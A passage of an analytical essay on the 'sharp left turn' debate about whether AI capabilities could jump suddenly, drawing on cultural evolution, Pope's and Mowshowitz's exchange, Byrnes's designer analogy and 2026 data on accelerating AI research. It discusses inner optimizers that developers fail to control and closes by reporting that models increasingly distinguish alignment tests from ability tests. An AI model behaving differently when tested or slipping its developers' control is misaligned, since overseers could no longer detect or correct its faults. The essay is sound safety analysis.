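Kulveit also treats mirror neurons as having evolved for the purpose, which is disputed. BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* describes the view of Heyes, Catmur and colleagues that the cells acquire their properties after birth, when an individual repeatedly sees and performs the same action at the same time. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers still debate how far genes guide this learning. Heyes and Catmur concluded in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022) that the relevant brain areas help to distinguish types of grip but not to infer what someone intends. None of this proves that the channels were saturated, since neither Pope nor Kulveit measured how much they could carry.

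The other evidence is that people have taught sign language to apes. Kulveit takes this to mean that ape brains are already general enough for language. He thinks that if someone taught sign language to a wild group, the knowledge might persist and make the animals fitter.

Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, found no evidence of grammar in a chimpanzee called Nim or in the other apes whose records they examined. They raised Nim among people who signed, and he learned 125 signs. His teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs, some of which looked like sentences because he tended to put certain signs in certain positions. But videotapes showed that a teacher's previous signing had prompted most of what he signed. The average length of his utterances did not grow between the ages of 26 and 45 months, whereas a child's would have. His longest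 utterance, at 16 signs, was a repetitive request for an orange.

The idea that signs might stick has some support. Macmillan's *Do Other Species Have Language?* reports that Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from people, trained her adopted son Loulis to use them. So apes can pass on something like a vocabulary, at least in captivity. But if they can't acquire grammar, an ape brain couldn't learn full language even if it were available. Some of the difference between humans and apes probably lies in the brain, which is also a problem for Pope's argument.

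### Why the benefit stayed out of reach

Dual inheritance theorists had proposed an answer to Kulveit's puzzle long before he posed it. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, begin by distinguishing learning from others from learning alone in their company. A young monkey that follows its mother finds the same foods, but it learns to eat them by itself. If its mother has found a cleverer technique, that technique is lost when she dies unless the young monkey can work it out too. Traditions of this kind stay within what one individual can learn alone, which may be why they stop growing. Accumulation requires observational learning, in which the learner picks up a new behaviour by watching it.

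The ability to learn by observation needs extra mental machinery, so it faces the same kind of fitness valley as a large brain. The first of their two models compares its benefit when it is rare with its benefit when it is common. Let δ be the chance that an individual learns a useful skill unaided, and γ the chance in each generation that the environment changes and makes the skill useless. If a learner watches one other individual, and the ability brings an average benefit *B* when it is rare, then its benefit when everyone has it is:

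*B* / (γ + (1 − γ)δ)

If δ and γ are both 1%, the benefit is about 50 times greater when the ability is common. If the ability's disadvantages outweigh its benefit when it is rare but not when it is common, it would persist in a population of imitators but could never spread from a handful of them. The second model, in which behaviour can improve over many generations, gives the same result.

This supports part of Pope's argument and part of Kulveit's. Pope is right that a large benefit could go unrealized, and Kulveit is right that the next small step may not have brought a net benefit. But it contradicts Pope's remark that there is nothing else to explain once we see how wastefully evolution treated learning. Boyd and Richerson think the ability probably began as a side effect of some other adaptation, perhaps the capacity to understand what others want and believe. They also point to capuchin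 monkeys, which are clever, sociable and good with tools but showed no sign of observational learning in the laboratory tests then available.

### Did brains stay the same while culture took off?

Pope never mentions dual inheritance theory, but his account, like the theory, attributes human success mostly to cumulative culture. Boyd and Richerson note that people with much the same brains can live in the Kalahari desert, on the Arctic tundra and in the forests of Paraguay because each group has inherited different skills. This is good evidence that culture can transform what people do without any change in their brains.

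Pope's account differs from dual inheritance theory on the longer history. Pope says evolution made very few changes to the brain's architecture while culture took humans far beyond their ancestors. In dual inheritance theory, genes and culture changed together over a very long period.

Pope's claim is plausible for the period since farming began. But by then people had been passing on complicated techniques for hundreds of thousands of years, so the survival of knowledge after death can't by itself explain why progress sped up so late. Larger populations, farming and writing are more likely triggers. If the leap is taken to mean the whole period since cumulative culture began, the timing fits his mechanism better, but progress was slow for most of that period, and brains changed during it.

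Pope could answer that a larger brain is not a new architecture, and that he allows for steady growth in scale. But according to the theory, culture drove some of that growth. If so, ability and accumulated knowledge each increased the other, which is a different mechanism from a fixed kind of brain gaining access to learning that was previously lost. Anyone arguing that AI development lacks the human mechanism has to consider this feedback too.

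Coevolution also makes it harder to tell what originally caused humanity's leap. Children today are far better than young chimpanzees at copying others, but this may not support Pope, because culture has shaped human genes for so long that the talent may be largely its product. Kulveit makes the point with dogs. Chihuahuas are very different from wolves, but that doesn't show that their ancestors had an unused capacity for loyalty.

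### What a known cause does to the evidence

Even if Pope's premises are true, his conclusion does not follow if the human leap is still evidence for something more general. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that it is in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He asked readers to imagine that civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and that humans consciously pursued genetic fitness. He thought it would be crazy if that history did not change our forecasts about AI. If a gradual history would have made a sharp left turn seem less likely, our actual history must make it seem more likely.

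Pope answered in the comments that the human leap's value as evidence depends on how probable it was under each hypothesis. He reads Soares as assuming the leap was almost certain if some general feature of learning systems causes such leaps, and almost impossible otherwise. The leap would then be strong evidence for the general feature. Pope thinks evolution's peculiar wastefulness made the leap almost certain either way, in which case we learn nothing about other learning systems from observing it.

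A wet pavement is normally evidence of rain, but not to someone who has just watched a neighbour hose it down. It might still have rained, and the chance of that is the same as it was before they saw the pavement. Similarly, Pope's explanation removes a reason to expect a sharp left turn but doesn't give a reason to rule one out.

Mowshowitz's rule about evidence is correct, but the effect on a forecast can be tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gradual human history had only a 1% chance of happening and would have lowered someone's forecast by ten percentage points. The history that did happen should then raise the forecast by about a tenth of a point. Pope called Mowshowitz's alternative world nearly impossible, which amounts to saying that a gradual history had a very small chance of happening.

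Mowshowitz accepted that if evolution was bound to produce the leap, people should discuss the mechanisms directly rather than cite the leap as evidence. But he added that most people would not find those mechanisms obvious without having seen the result. People can easily call an outcome inevitable afterwards, especially when they have only one case to explain. Informed people also still disagree about what the mechanism was, as the dispute with Kulveit shows.

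Someone who is only partly convinced by Pope should therefore discard only part of the evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person has 80% confidence in his account. They would put the chance of a sharp left turn at 10% if he is right and at 30% if he is wrong. Their overall forecast should be:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

The human case has lost four-fifths of its influence but still adds four points. At 50% confidence, the forecast would be 20%.

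Eighty per cent looks too high for Pope's original account, given how long brains and culture changed together. It is easier to defend for the looser claim that accumulated culture was the main cause of the leap, but that claim does less to distinguish AI from humans. The 30% is also open to challenge. Kulveit rejects Pope's history, but he also distrusts using human evolution to draw strong conclusions about sudden jumps, because nobody understands the human leap well enough.

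## Whether AI development could repeat the human jump

Pope's second premise is that AI development lacks whatever caused the human leap. In his account, individual brains did nearly all the learning during human evolution, and the results were lost when those individuals died. Pope says AI companies do almost the opposite. The best known way to get the most ability from a fixed amount of computing power is to train one large model. A developer who imitated evolution would split the same computing power among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. Companies do run small experiments first, but these use little computing power. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

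AI companies do waste some learning, because they train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before, so reusing the old work wouldn't help much. If each model uses *r* times as much as its predecessor, then all the earlier models together used this fraction of what the newest one needs:

1/*r* + 1/*r*² + 1/*r*³ + … = 1/(*r* − 1)

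That is about 11% if *r* is ten and 50% if *r* is three. Even perfect reuse would be a modest gain, whereas Pope estimates the human overhang at a factor of about a billion.

He also points to experiments in which researchers put one learning process inside another. A method called Model Agnostic Meta Learning used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop, but later work got about the same performance with almost all of that computation removed. Pope concludes that an AI developer could repeat the human leap, for the same reasons, only by doing three things:

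1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose training objective doesn't mention human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention.

Mowshowitz thought all three conditions were stricter than necessary. An inner optimizer is just as dangerous if nobody meant to create it. It needs only enough optimization power to be better at the tasks that matter, not a billion times more. Developers could supervise it constantly and still fail to control it. He notes that natural selection never stopped acting on human reproduction, but it hasn't kept modern cultures focused on having children.

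These objections show that AI could leap ahead without meeting Pope's conditions. Pope accepts this, since his conditions describe only a repeat of the human leap by the same mechanism.

### AI research as a form of culture

Pope allows two other routes to a fast takeoff. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they could gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. Both routes resemble culture, because the output of one generation helps train the next. But Pope expects a smaller jump than culture produced, since neither route would suddenly release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects developers to be able to study both routes in existing systems, and he sees no reason for AI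 systems' abilities to suddenly become more general unless their training data becomes correspondingly broader.

Mowshowitz thinks that what Pope describes is the human leap happening again. He compares AI systems that improve AI to people working out how to train other people, and AI systems that seek out data to parents preparing lessons for their children. He expects that research could speed up by orders of magnitude if an AI could match a human researcher while working faster and in many copies. He also doubts that experiments on today's systems will reveal much about more general ones, because whether they do is the point in dispute.

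Pope is probably right that the relative jump would be smaller, because culture only had to outpace natural selection, while AIs doing research would have to outpace human researchers. But for anyone trying to respond, calendar time matters more than the relative size of the jump. If AI made research 100 times faster, ten years of progress would take about five weeks.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has sped up, though by much less than that. One measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before its developers train it further to reason or be helpful. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures that November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed them for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026).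 The figures cover 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

This could be a sign of AI speeding up AI research, but there is a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026, pseudonymous) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used. If so, AI development did have a resource overhang, but it amounted to about two years of work.

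Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about what loss leaves out when presenting Anthropic's own curve. Two broader indices of ability show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The sevenfold change therefore shouldn't be read as a sevenfold change in how fast AI is becoming more capable.

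METR's separate assessment of Anthropic bears more directly on Pope's first route. Davidson (2026) explains in *Updates from METR report* that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed although growth in training compute did not accelerate, and that METR guesses AI was the main cause. Davidson takes this as moderate evidence that AI could keep accelerating its own development. But he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back.

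The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI agents doing research caused the doubling (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused that speedup. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from this kind of training a year later.

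Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links faster progress to reasoning models. Progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time these models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training models for such conditions. This fits Pope's expectation that gains will follow the training data, and it fits a sudden rise in general ability less well.

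So far, the acceleration looks more like Pope's forecast than Mowshowitz's. But Mowshowitz was describing AI that can replace a human researcher, which may not exist yet. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026).

### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

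Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, thinks Pope explained only part of what makes culture powerful. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data.

Byrnes says this kind of progress has three ingredients: people generate and pass on ideas, select the better ones, and keep building on those with no fixed end point. He thinks Pope covers only the first. Pope argues that language models take in far more human knowledge than any animal could, so he expects no jump like the one our ancestors made. Byrnes replies that an AI with only this ingredient can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, if people supply the other two. He thinks an AI with all three could go arbitrarily far beyond human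 knowledge.

Selection is easy where something outside the AI can check the result. A chess program can detect who won, and proof checkers such as Lean can confirm that a formal proof is correct. No such check exists for military strategy, law or running a business. Humans built mathematics without proof checkers, relying on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together. Pope says that an AI can teach itself wherever it is better at judging answers than at producing them. Byrnes adds that this judgement can improve with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers.

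This also affects Pope's second route to a fast takeoff, because Pope doubts that an AI could master a new field without collecting new data from it. But some scientists make far more progress than others with the same number of measurements, and Byrnes often finds useful results in published data that nobody had analysed well. An AI with good judgement might therefore advance quickly without running many experiments.

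Mathematics is now the clearest case of AI going beyond existing human knowledge. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's mathematicians, working with its AI model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean code. When Byrnes wrote, no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. He would still partly discount this result, because Lean could check the proof perfectly and people took part. But a proof checker can only accept or reject the steps it receives. The mathematicians or Claude had to decide which steps were worth trying, and it is hard to tell how much of that judgement was Claude's.

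In software, automated tests measure only part of what matters. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The tests checked whether the code worked, but the maintainers also cared whether it belonged in the project.

Byrnes's third ingredient was also missing in early 2025. A model could correct itself during a conversation, but it lost the correction when the conversation ended, because only training changed its permanent knowledge. A person who notices a mistake can drop the belief for good, and a textbook editor can remove the mistake so that the next generation of students doesn't learn it.

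A model may work out something useful in many separate conversations and keep none of it, much like the loss that Pope attributes to other animals. Pope counts only the computing power that goes into training, so his argument leaves out what could be gained by keeping this knowledge. The gain may not be large, since many conversations cover the same ground, and developers can already recover some of it by training later models on records of earlier ones' work.

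Byrnes is asking whether a system can keep improving by itself, as humans did when they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with much the same brains. Faster pretraining doesn't give a system this ability, and OpenAI's loss figures don't measure it, because they compare models that the company trained. AI agents do now leave lasting work that later agents can build on. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. This is a kind of accumulation, much as a library is for people, but it doesn't require the deployed model to change its permanent knowledge.

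Byrnes expects future AI to have all three ingredients. He thinks the change will probably be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, but he fears people will waste that time.

### AI as a collective brain

Henrich calls a population that pools its members' knowledge a collective brain. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether AI would be a far better one. AI systems can copy everything they know, exchange it without words and run in enormous numbers. Patel suggested that people would seem as isolated to them as the Tasmanians.

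Henrich saw great potential in this but said he had no strong opinions. He worried mainly about sameness. Many inventions began as copying mistakes or chance meetings, and wars, pandemics and bad weather force human societies to try new things. A system that copied itself perfectly might lose these sources of novelty and keep working the same way long after circumstances had changed.

In Henrich's 2004 model of skill, going from a thousand learners to a million nearly doubles the gain from copying the best attempt, as long as the results vary as much as before. But if a million copies of an AI all make the same attempt, none is better than the rest, so the group would keep its skills without improving them, however large it was. In practice, AI systems can give varied answers to the same question, and Henrich agreed that developers could run many different versions.

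### Would alignment methods keep working?

Faster progress would be less dangerous if alignment carried over to more capable systems. Pope expects that it mostly will, and denies that human history suggests otherwise. Soares treats contraception as a failure that appeared when a system trained in one environment was placed in another. Pope says that people keep learning throughout their lives, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, and should be expected to behave differently, as would two copies of an AI system trained on different data.

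Mowshowitz accepted that this explains the difference, but did not find it reassuring. He argued that if training data and conditions determine a learner's goals, they will also determine the goals of future AI systems, which developers will train in new ways on new data. A partial answer for Pope is that developers can choose that data and check the results, which evolution could not do. That is a reason to trust developers, but it doesn't follow from the distinction between training runs.

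Pope's more direct evidence came from existing AI. He listed eight alignment techniques, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, and eleven recent advances in ability, such as better ways to balance a model's size against its training data. He expected none of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance to fail catastrophically. He thought a new design might upset some settings, but ordinary engineering could fix that. The main exception was methods that depend on a model's internal structure. He also urged researchers to test randomly chosen pairings to measure how much the advances interfere with the techniques.

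Pope was less confident about AI systems that refine their own training data, because models get their values mostly from data, and repeatedly training a model on its own output could have strange effects. He still thought the risk was manageable. Mowshowitz granted that success on current models was somewhat encouraging, since failure would have been bad news. But the methods Pope listed had been tried on systems of broadly similar ability, and the sharp left turn is a prediction about much more capable ones.

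### The designer who came back

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he replaces it with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. She gives them brains that learn and innate drives that reward sweet food and punish injury. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design, then leaves and comes back in 2025.

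People eat ice cream, explore imaginary worlds in video games, and take drugs to suppress the hunger they evolved to feel. Evolution produced fairly good results without making anyone care about genetic fitness itself, but this lack of concern mattered more as people gained the power to remake their surroundings.

In this version, Ev corresponds to AI programmers and learning within a lifetime to AI training. This avoids much of Pope's objection, because the analogy doesn't depend on natural selection being slow or wasteful. Modern people still learned from different data than their ancestors did, but earlier people created much of that data without Ev's involvement. An AI that keeps inventing things could likewise put itself in situations its programmers never considered.

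Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace dispute that humans have abandoned genetic fitness. As Byrnes summarizes their view, people haven't gone extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Birth rates in most countries are below the level that keeps a population steady, but humans might still reasonably be considered a success overall by the standard of genetic fitness.

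Whether Ev, the imagined designer of humans, should be pleased with how they turned out depends on what she wanted. If future medicine replaced DNA with another molecule, she might not mind, or she might regard it as a disaster. Byrnes thinks there is no answer to which goal Ev had, because a designer with either goal could have produced the same ancient humans. Cannell and Grace show that contraception is weak evidence that Ev failed completely. But she would still have been surprised, and AI developers have more at stake in a surprise than she did.

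Ev was also away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can inspect a system and correct it while it works, which Byrnes calls an important difference. Optimists add that people have preferences about many things they don't know how to do. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still object to making one, so an AI that has learned human preferences could apply them to abilities no human has. Byrnes doubts that those preferences would keep guiding a system that repeatedly changes its own ideas and options. He also doubts that people will stay closely involved once AI can make progress without them.

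Correcting a system also depends on noticing that something is wrong, which may be getting harder. In November 2026, researchers writing in METR's notes found that recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from ability tests, often because the setting looked fake.
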